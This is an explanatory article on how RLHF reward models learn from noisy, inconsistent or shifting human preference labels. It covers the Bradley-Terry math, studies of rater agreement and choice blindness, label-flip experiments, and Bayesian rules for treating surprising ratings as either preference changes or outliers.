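# Handling noisy or shifting human feedback in reward model learning

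## What does a reward model learn from human ratings, and what makes a rating surprising?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that learns from human ratings to score the outputs of another system, such as a chatbot's answers. Developers then use these scores to train that system to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it when people can recognise a good output but cannot write a formula for one.

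People cannot rate everything a system produces in training, so the procedure needs a model of their ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught simulated robots and Atari game players by asking people to compare video clips one or two seconds long. The human feedback covered less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest. Developers can also train a separate reward model with standard supervised methods and test it on its own, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But if the reward model learns the wrong lesson from one rating, the error can affect the score of every similar output.

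Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows interfaces that collect ratings as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as a score of 1 to 5 for a single answer, or on an eight-point scale, which raters of early Claude models used to mark which of two answers was better and by how much. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs and reduces each judgement to a preference label, which records only which of two outputs the rater preferred. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than they gave absolute scores.

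### From a label to an update

Getting scores out of labels requires an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let d, the reward gap, be the first output's score minus the second's. The probability that a rater prefers the first output is then

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

A gap of 0 between two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter.

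The model therefore allows for some disagreement. If raters pick the first answer three times out of four, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which predicts that one label in four will favor the second answer. A reward model learns how often raters choose one output over another, but not why.

Training searches for scores that make the collected labels probable. Each label contributes a loss of −log σ(d), where d is now the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. This loss is the surprise of the label on a logarithmic scale: close to zero if the reward model gave the label a high probability, and growing without limit as that probability falls. The slope of the loss sets how hard the label pushes on the gap. Since the derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), the slope is

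−σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / σ(d) = −(1 − σ(d)).

The minus sign means training reduces the loss by widening the gap in favour of the chosen output. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, the probability the reward model assigned to the opposite label.

Suppose a reward model scores answer A three points above answer B. A label in favour of A has d = 3 and a factor of 1 − 0.953 = 0.047. A label in favour of B has d = −3 and a factor of 0.953. Ordinary training therefore gives the label that contradicts the model about twenty times the influence of the one that agrees with it. The ratio is exp(|d|), so at a gap of 5 it is nearly 150.

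If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the few strong pushes from contradicting labels cancel the many weak ones from agreeing labels. With a real gap of 3, for example, contradicting labels arrive about a twentieth as often as agreeing ones. If something else raises their share of the labels from 4.7% to 10%, the fitted gap shrinks from 3 to 2.2, whatever the cause.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the size of a neural network's update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the network's internal representations of the two outputs. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are far apart, but two programs that differ by a single logical error are close together, so a label on the programs may change the reward model only slightly even when the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, a test collection for reward models,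 pairs from reasoning tasks produced the smallest updates on average, and correcting for the distance improved results on those tasks by over 5%. The twentyfold ratio therefore applies to opposite labels on the same pair of outputs, not to a surprising label on one pair and an expected label on another.

### Fixed datasets and online learning

The simplest method is to collect the labels once, train the reward model on them, freeze it, and then train the other system against it. Its weakness is that as the other system learns, it begins to produce outputs unlike any that people rated. Christiano and colleagues tried this with the video game Pong, using comparisons only from the beginning of training. The reward model captured part of the goal, and the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

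Online learning collects new ratings throughout training. In the version *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each round samples a prompt and two answers from the current system, obtains a preference label, adds it to the dataset, refits the reward model to all the labels so far, and then updates the system. Refitting takes more computation every round. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an update that uses each new label once, without storing the earlier ones. In the paper's simplified setting, where the score is a weighted sum of known features, each label changes the estimate in proportion to the prediction error times the difference between the two answers' features. A running summary of past labels scales this change down, so a label moves the estimate less when earlier labels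 have already covered the same features.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in online learning that updated the reward model after every batch of 64 labels and capped the size of each update. Combined with a method for choosing informative pairs, this matched the results of training on a fixed dataset of 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. However, the labels came from a larger reward model that simulated human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment did not include careless raters, dishonest raters or changing preferences.

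Online methods mostly exist to handle changing outputs, and much of this work assumes that the preference behind the labels stays fixed. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that a single unknown set of weights generates every label. Under that assumption, a change in what raters want can only appear as a long run of improbable labels.

Online learning predates the use of fixed datasets. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to systems such as TAMER (2009), which learned directly from a person's rewards, and to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, training a reward model while comparisons were still arriving. Work on language models then relied mainly on fixed datasets, but Li and colleagues note that the Claude and LLaMA-2 projects improved their models by collecting new preferences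 over several rounds. Current practice ranges from refitting the reward model periodically, as in those projects, to updating it with each batch, as in the DeepMind experiment.

### What can lie behind a surprising rating

A label that contradicts a gap of 3 gets the factor 0.953 no matter why the rater gave it. Such a label has at least seven possible causes, some of which are reasons to discard it and others reasons to trust it over what the reward model has learned.

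The simplest explanation for a surprising rating is a slip. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe a chatbot that repeated the user's prompt instead of answering it. One rater scored this failure 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests careless reading the second time. A learner should ignore slips it can identify, but it usually can't identify them. It then has to average over many labels, which relies on the slips erring in both directions. The plain Bradley-Terry model handles slips badly when one output is much better than the other, because it implies that the error rate approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues found that people still make errors in these cases, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. The predicted chance that a rater picks the worse output then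 never falls below 5%.

An unformed opinion is harder to deal with, because there may be no preference for the rating to misreport. One rater in the data of Ghafouri and colleagues saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The average, 53, describes no preference that this person held, so such ratings are best ignored or given little weight. Averaging does make sense, however, when the rater weighs real considerations but has not settled between them. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a reward model can learn it as a weak one.

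A rating can be surprising because it comes from a rater with different tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Raters disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better, and nobody had made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in the two datasets they studied were of this sort. The learner should model the tastes separately. Averaging them would produce a score that suits neither group, and the common practice of keeping only the majority's choice is worse, because it trains the reward model to firmly prefer one answer even when raters were divided. Zhang and colleagues instead give each output a distribution of scores, whose spread reflects the disagreement. This method separated contested pairs from uncontested ones better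 than standard reward models did, improving AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Raters may also lie. For example, a shopkeeper rating a shopping assistant might mark every answer that recommends the shop as the better one. The learner should ignore these labels rather than average them, since they all push in the same direction and won't cancel out. The gradient makes this worse, because a false label that contradicts a reward gap of 3 pushes almost twice as hard as one on an evenly matched pair, where the factor is 0.5.

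In other cases the rater is honest and consistent but cares about something the model cannot represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carries cups. A person pushes the arm down to keep the cups near the table, but no objective the robot can consider includes distance from the table. An ordinary learner would pick whichever available objective best fits the push, and so learn something false. Their robot also estimates how well any of its objectives explains the person's behaviour, and learns little from the push if none explains it well. This is only a stopgap, and *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) argues that the robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it. Bobu and colleagues concede that a flexible model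 will often find some objective that fits a single input fairly well, and so mistake a missing consideration for slight noise. Large neural reward models are very flexible, so they are probably more prone to this error than the robot was.

The surprising rating may instead concern a kind of output that the reward model was not trained on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) mentions a reward model trained on answers in the style of the Qwen language models and then applied to answers from Llama, which may differ in length, quality and structure. A gap of 3 between the scores of two such answers is an extrapolation, supported by few or no relevant ratings. The learner should follow the surprising label, but only for outputs of that kind, so it needs some record of where its scores are well supported. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on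 different samples of the labels and used the disagreement among the models as a rough measure of uncertainty, though choosing comparisons by this measure worsened performance on some tasks.

The remaining case is a preference change, a lasting change in what the raters want. Lambert observes that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. Suppose that people who use a coding assistant at first like long explanations and later, once they know the tool, want only the code. The learner should follow them, and the large factor that makes a slip so damaging now helps it do so. Refitting to the whole history loses most of that advantage. If 1,000 labels support a gap of 3 and the raters then reverse their preference completely, a reward model that weighs all labels equally needs another 1,000 before the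 gap returns to zero, and until then it keeps scoring long explanations higher.

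## How often are human ratings wrong, inconsistent or unstable?

How a learner should treat a surprising rating depends on how common each possible cause is. The rating is probably informative if raters rarely make mistakes, but probably not if a quarter of all labels are random. Researchers can't directly measure how common each cause is, because they have no record of a rater's true preferences to check labels against. Instead, they compare ratings from different people on the same output, or from one person on two occasions.

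### Agreement between raters

Much of the evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled with the answer a human preferred. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that the dataset's researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. Wu also recruited fifty new participants, who agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

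An agreement rate like 63% is consistent with several error rates, including zero. If everyone shares the same true preference on each pair and independently misreports it with probability f, two people agree with probability (1 − f)² + f², so 63% agreement implies that f is about 25%. If the researchers never err, the raters must misreport 37% of the time. Wu takes the same 63% to imply baseline noise of 10–15%, which neither assumption produces. It is also possible that nobody made a mistake and people's tastes differ. On a pair that divides people three to one, two people picked at random agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

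Disagreement rates in other datasets depend on what researchers count as disagreement. In MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, Zhang and colleagues found conflicting choices on about 39% of pairs, even after excluding pairs where raters had only slight preferences. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and outside raters judged the same 209 pairs, with "same quality" as a third option. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. Without the third option, raters who saw a tie would have to pick a side, and their labels would be close to random.

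Totals can hide this instability. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, annotators sorted 400 items twice into unhelpful, harmful and acceptable. They labeled 184 items unhelpful in one round and 183 in the other, but agreement on individual items was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A reward model trains on the individual labels, so stable totals don't show that its training data is reliable.

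Raters agree almost completely on some material. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 generated responses, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. Agreement also varies within a dataset. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which raters split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous.

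*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise without asking anyone to rate the data again. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier trained on the data gives it a low probability.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
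| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

This method treats every surprising label as noise, but it can flag a label because the rater has a minority taste, the question is hard or the classifier is weak, just as easily as because the rater made a mistake. The format of the labels probably matters too. The HH-RLHF count is exactly twice the number of pairs in the training set, which suggests that Pan and colleagues labelled each answer separately, as good if the rater chose it and bad if not. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. HelpSteer avoids this problem because it has a helpfulness score for each answer. The 39% is therefore weak evidence that HH-RLHF's raters were ten times as careless as HelpSteer's.

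### When the same person rates twice

When the same person rates the same answers twice, differences in taste between people can't explain any inconsistency. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a fixed preference and made independent mistakes, they would have chosen the answer they liked less 20% of the time in each session. This estimate is rough because participants could also switch to "about the same", and with only 75 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. Choices first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

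Ratings are steadier on other tasks. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) describes an annotator who assigned topics to news articles twice and matched their own earlier labels with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 (alpha, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement). In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeat rating fell within one point of the first. Yet agreement between different people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33. These were not preference ratings, but they show that raters can disagree without being wrong, because each can consistently apply a different standard. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset with 100 harm ratings for each of 150 prompts, the raters' demographic and psychological traits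 explained part of the disagreement, which would not happen if the disagreement came only from carelessness.

### From no opinion to a genuine preference

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people answered the same political questions months apart and their two sets of answers were only weakly related. They argue that ratings of chatbots also vary in how much signal they carry. A non-attitude, which comes from a rater who has no preference but answers because the task requires an answer, carries none. A constructed preference, which the rater assembles on the spot from whatever comes to mind, carries some, and a genuine preference carries the most. They also describe measurement artifacts, which come from careless reading or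 confusion about the task.

They would discount non-attitudes, question raters more carefully where preferences are constructed, and repair the task where it causes artifacts. To tell these kinds of rating apart, they check whether a rating stays the same when it is repeated later, when the wording changes, or when the two answers swap order, none of which should matter. They also check whether a rater takes consistent positions on related items. On a 100-point scale, they count two ratings up to 15 points apart as the same. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" passes all these checks while measuring the wrong thing.

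Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to PluriHarms and to PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. The same person scored two similar prompts at least 15 points apart in 36% of the PluriHarms pairs and 20% of the PRISM pairs. A robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave 55%. All of these rates probably overstate inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 20% figure involved the same response, and a person may well score different responses differently. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children at risk.

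The three remaining PluriHarms pairs give a cleaner measure of inconsistency because the prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the first version arguably sounds more reckless.

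The researchers also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored an identical exchange twice and given different scores. In one case, a person scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15. The researchers judged 25 cases to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be measurement artifacts and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled view. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the sample cannot show how often people contradict themselves. They judged all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, to be non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide the category.

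They then looked at how inconsistency affects harm scores. For each PluriHarms rater, they computed an inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random sample of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores are no more alike within a theme than across themes. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and mean score was −0.65.

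According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the paper's details support smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap in mean rating between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much. To test verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most scored the prompt above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The abstract's figure probably adds the two, since 28 prompts is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters would then flip only about 11%. PluriHarms, the source of the prompts, also favored borderline cases, whose verdicts flip easily.

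It is also unclear whether consistent raters are better. Prompts within a theme differ in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones can get a higher ratio than one who marks the whole theme as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. They found no easy way to screen for inconsistency, since demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it and the raters did not divide into good and bad groups. Their cheapest proposal is to show each rater 5–8% of the items twice, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

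### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether people would notice if someone replaced their choice with its opposite. Fifty participants each chose between two answers on 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. On four of these pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had selected it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". This is called choice blindness, and psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

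The experiment shows that people rarely correct a false record of their choice. The 91% figure is not an error rate, because the experiment doesn't show how often people would choose differently if they saw the same pair again. Nor does it mean that 91% of preferences are empty. In 34.5% of the swaps, the written explanation matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered something of their choice. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the substituted text, and 35.5% were too vague to trace. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants described the swap although they had never objected to it.

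### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

Wu then reversed between 0% and 50% of HH-RLHF's labels at random and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. On pairs whose labels were left alone, the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of the training labels were reversed for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger. Pairwise accuracy, the standard check, is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen answer higher. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points at 30%.

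The Bradley-Terry model largely explains why accuracy misses the damage. If people truly prefer the first output with probability p, and random errors reverse labels at flip rate f, the share of labels for the first output is

q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p.

Random label flips shrink the fitted reward gap between two outputs toward zero, but they don't change which output is ahead as long as the flip rate is below 50%. A gap of 3 shrinks to 1.8 at a flip rate of 10% and to 0.8 at 30%. Accuracy doesn't measure this shrinkage because it depends only on which output is ahead.

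With limited data, small gaps are easier to get wrong, so a developer can't correct for the shrinkage just by rescaling. At 10% corruption, the smaller model already ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on unaltered labels as the judge. The benefit over picking at random shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, while the corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising as they had more answers to choose from. The judge was trained on the same imperfect dataset, so this test measures how far the corrupted models depart from the judge, not from what people want.

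### Errors that depend on the output or lean one way

The reassuring result for random errors requires every pair to have the same flip rate. Suppose people who read carefully prefer a correct proof A to a proof B with an obvious slip 80% of the time, and to a proof C with a subtle but fatal error 90% of the time. Suppose also that raters flip 5% of the labels comparing A with B, but 35% of those comparing A with C, because they often miss the error in C. The formula then gives A 77% of the labels against B and 62% against C. A reward model trained on these comparisons places C closer to A than B is, so it ranks C above B even though C is the worst proof. More labels of the same kind would not correct the ranking. Pan and colleagues derive a related result that the higher an output's own error probability, the more false labels dominate what the model learns about it.

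Wu reversed 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest reward gap or on those with the smallest. Reversing labels on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clear pairs left most of it intact. This is worrying because raters are least certain about close pairs. It is also surprising because a false label on a clear pair produces a larger update in ordinary training. The test covered only one dataset and two small models.

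Errors that lean one way are worse still, because collecting more ratings does not reduce them. If individual scores miss the true value by 20 points in random directions, the average of 100 scores will typically miss by about 2. If raters are also 5 points too lenient on average, that error stays at 5 no matter how many raters there are. With preference labels, a shared bias can reverse the ranking. If raters treat a reassuring tone as adding 1 point to an answer's score, a reassuring answer that is 0.5 points worse than one with a neutral tone will win by 0.5.

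The reworded prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues studied show both random and systematic error. More than a fifth of raters scored the two versions of a question about security research over 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences nearly cancelled. For the two reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording moved raters in a common direction, so adding more raters would not have removed the difference.

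### Do raters change as they work?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could bias ratings in a consistent direction. A rater under prolonged stress or distress might come to favor different answers, such as intensely validating ones. This effect averages out if each rater's state varies independently around a normal one, but the reward model learns it if many raters work under the same strain or one state persists for long enough. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but doesn't provide evidence that the bias exists. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Pan and colleagues name fatigue as a cause of inconsistent labels, but their experiments use artificial errors.

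Raters' standards might also shift because they see more outputs. Someone who has read hundreds of fluent answers may stop giving credit for fluency. Wu points to earlier choice-blindness experiments in which secretly swapping people's choices affected what they chose later, so taking part in a rating task can alter a preference. But Wu's own study did not follow raters over time. A repeat test could detect a shift if it recorded whether each score rose or fell, as well as how many changed. Random slips should raise scores about as often as they lower them, while a stricter standard should lower most of the scores that change. Even then, lower scores for old answers could mean either that raters had become tired or that they had learned to recognise something better.

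## Should a surprising rating change the model more or less?

Statistics offers exact rules for how far a learner should follow a change in a rater's score when the reason for the change is unknown, but each rule depends on an assumption about what causes surprises. If the learner assumes that preferences can change abruptly, a surprising rating should raise its learning rate, which is the fraction of each prediction error that it adds to its estimate. If it assumes that ratings are occasionally meaningless, a surprising rating should lower the learning rate. If it assumes neither, surprise should not affect the learning rate.

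### A learning rate that ignores surprise

The standard method when neither is expected is the Kalman filter, which estimates a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use it as the starting point for a theory of how people and animals learn. Applied to ratings, the filter assumes that the true value of an output drifts a little between ratings, and that each rating equals the true value plus random noise. Both the drift and the noise follow a bell curve. The variance of the drift is the volatility, v, and the variance of the noise is the rating noise, s. The learner also keeps track of its own uncertainty, w, which is the variance of its belief about the true value. For each new rating it calculates

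learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (rating − old estimate)

new w = (1 − learning rate) × (w + v).

The learning rate is the share of the expected error that comes from uncertainty about the true value rather than from noise in the rating. With w = v = 0.5 and s = 1, the rate is 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway to the rating. Raising the rating noise s to 9 cuts the rate to 0.1, because a single rating now contains little information. If s stays at 1 and the drift v rises to 3.5, the rate is 0.8, because old ratings are a poor guide to a value that changes this quickly. The rate of 0.1 would not last, because a learner that adjusts little to each rating becomes less certain over time, so w grows until the rate settles at about 0.21.

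Piray and Daw review experiments that found both effects in people, who learned faster when the true value changed often and more slowly when observations were noisier. In practice, the learner also has to estimate v and s, which is difficult because both make ratings harder to predict.

The learning rate does not depend on the size of the current error. At a rate of 0.5, a rating 2 points above the estimate raises it by 1 point, and a rating 20 points above raises it by 10. With these settings the typical error is only about 1.4 points (the square root of w + v + s), so an error of 20 should essentially never happen, but the filter still moves the estimate halfway to the rating. Under the filter's assumptions, neither drift nor noise can produce a rare large jump, so the most likely explanation is that both were extraordinarily large at once, in their usual proportions.

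Ordinary reward model training has a similar property. The developer's step size, which multiplies the prediction error, is the same for every label, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction changes the model more only because its error is larger.

A constant learning rate works badly when changes are rare and large. In *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019) simulated a learner with a constant rate and found that no single rate performed well both right after a change and during the stable period that followed. A high rate adapts quickly to the change but then keeps adjusting to noise, while a low rate has the opposite problem.

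### When a surprise suggests a change

Liakoni and colleagues replace the drift with change points. Their example is a friend who arrives at a coffee shop at about the same time every day, until a new bridge shortens her journey. At each step, the true value jumps with probability p to a new value unrelated to the old one, and otherwise stays the same. After a jump, earlier ratings provide no information about the new value, so the learner's belief returns to its initial prior, the belief it held before it received any ratings.

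Suppose that a rating has probability P₀ under the initial prior and P₁ under the current belief. The chance of a change followed by this rating is pP₀, and the chance of no change followed by this rating is (1 − p)P₁. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a change has happened, now that the rating has arrived:

pP₀ / (pP₀ + (1 − p)P₁).

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − p)P₁, and writing m for p/(1 − p) and S for P₀/P₁, turns this into

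mS / (1 + mS).

Liakoni and colleagues call S the Bayes Factor Surprise. It measures how many times more probable the rating is for a learner starting from scratch than for one that trusts its current belief. The learner's new belief is a weighted average of two beliefs. The first, with weight mS/(1 + mS), is what the learner would believe if this were the only rating it had ever seen. The second, with the remaining weight, comes from adding the rating to everything learned so far. This average is exact Bayesian inference under the change-point assumption.

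Suppose a learner starts by assuming that raters could prefer answer B to answer A at any rate from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely. It then receives 18 labels in a row favoring A. If its calculation assumes that nothing changed during those labels, it gives the next label a 5% chance of favoring B. If that label favors B, S is 0.5/0.05 = 10. With p = 0.01, mS is about 0.1 and the weight on restarting is about 0.09.

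Adding the label to the other 18 would raise the predicted chance of B from 5% to 9.5%. Restarting would raise it to 67%, because the learner would have seen only one label, which favored B. The weighted average of the two predictions is 14.8%, so allowing for a change roughly doubles the effect of the label. If the label had favored A, S would have been 0.53 and the probability of a change would have fallen from 1% to about 0.5%.

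The effect depends heavily on p. The same label, with S still at 10, gets a restart weight of only 1% if p is 0.001, but 53% if p is 0.1. The effect also depends on how much evidence the learner already has. Suppose the 5% prediction came from 998 labels, 49 of them for B. Ordinary updating would raise it only to 5.1%, but allowing for a change with p = 0.01 would raise it to 10.7%. Allowing for changes therefore makes the most difference to a learner with a long history, whether it helps because a change happened or hurts because none did.

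A rating can be very improbable without suggesting a change. Suppose B is an obviously wrong proof, and both the current model and a learner starting from scratch give a label for B a 5% chance. S is then 0.05/0.05 = 1, and the probability of a change stays at 1%, because a fresh set of preferences would explain the label no better than the old ones. S and improbability rank labels in the same order when the initial prior gives both labels an even chance, but they may not when it favors one label, as it does here. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, identify 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sort them by what they measure: the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, the probability of a change, the same mismatch corrected for confidence, or the amount that a belief moves.

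### The same surprise as a reason to ignore the rating

The learner that has seen 18 labels for A may instead face raters whose preferences never change but who click at random with probability 0.01. The label for B then has a probability of 0.5 if it is a random click and 0.05 if it is not. These are the same numbers as in the change-point case, so S is again 10 and the weight is 0.09.

A random click contains no information about what the rater prefers, so if the label is an outlier, the learner should keep its earlier belief. It therefore gives a weight of 0.09 to the old prediction of 5% and a weight of 0.91 to the 9.5% that an ordinary update would produce. The result is 9.1%, slightly below the ordinary update, whereas the learner that expected changes arrived at 14.8%. Both learners treat the label as equally surprising and assign the same probability to something unusual having happened.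 Their predictions differ because one treats the unusual event as a change in the rater's preferences and the other treats it as a random click.

Liakoni and colleagues state this result in general form. The learner divides its belief between adding the new observation to the old ones and either starting again, if surprises come from changes, or ignoring the observation, if they come from outliers.

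The reversal is small for this label because S is only 10. A numerical rating can be far more improbable than that. Let k be the ordinary learning rate, and let q be the probability that a rating came from the rare event, whichever kind it is. If the rare event is a change, and the learner takes the rating as its new estimate whenever one happens, the overall learning rate is

(1 − q)k + q.

If the rare event is an outlier, the learning rate is

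(1 − q)k.

The gap between the two rates is q. For an expected rating, q is close to zero, so the assumption hardly matters. As the rating becomes more surprising, the first rate rises toward 1 and the second falls toward 0.

*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) includes a model that allows for both kinds of event in one sequence. The table below applies the model's formulas to ratings between 0 and 100. The learner's estimate is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the rating noise has a standard deviation of 10, so k is 0.2. Two percent of ratings come from rare events, which are equally likely to produce any rating on the scale.

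| Rating | Probability of a rare event | Points moved if rare events are changes | Points moved if they are outliers | Points moved if they are half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 2.8% | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 17% | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 90 | 77% | 32.8 | 1.8 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 99% | 49.7 | 0.1 | 24.9 |

With a fixed learning rate of 0.2, a rating of 90 would move an estimate of 50 up by 8 points. A learner designed to track changes moves it by 33, and one designed to discount outliers moves it by less than 2. A rating of 90 moves the second learner's estimate less than a rating of 60 does, even though the error is four times as large.

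The last column describes a learner that considers changes and outliers equally likely. A rating of 90 moves its estimate 17 points, which is much too far if the rater slipped and not far enough if preferences changed. The rating can't be used to tell which happened, because both kinds of event produce it with the same probability. But it does make the learner much less certain. In this model, the standard deviation of the learner's belief grows from 5 to almost 19, which raises its ordinary learning rate from 0.2 to about 0.78, so the next rating counts for much more.

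A single rating can help distinguish a change in preferences from an outlier when the two would produce different ratings. A rater with a fresh set of preferences has a 5% chance of choosing the obviously wrong proof, while a random click has a 50% chance. If preference changes and random clicks are equally common, a label favoring that proof is ten times more likely to come from a random click than from new preferences.

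### Do people make the same reversal?

Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, tested whether people adjust their learning in this way. Thirty-nine participants played a game in which an invisible cannon at the center of a circle fired one ball per round. They placed a shield where they expected the next ball to land, and earned a bonus based on how many balls they blocked. The learning rate is how far participants moved the shield after a shot, divided by how far the ball had landed from the shield's center.

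Participants played two versions, with 240 rounds of each. In the changepoint version, the cannon had a 14% chance each round of swinging to a random new direction, and otherwise kept its aim. In the oddball version, the aim drifted slowly, and 14% of the balls landed at a random point on the circle. A ball that landed far from the shield was therefore a good guide to the next ball in the changepoint version but useless in the oddball version.

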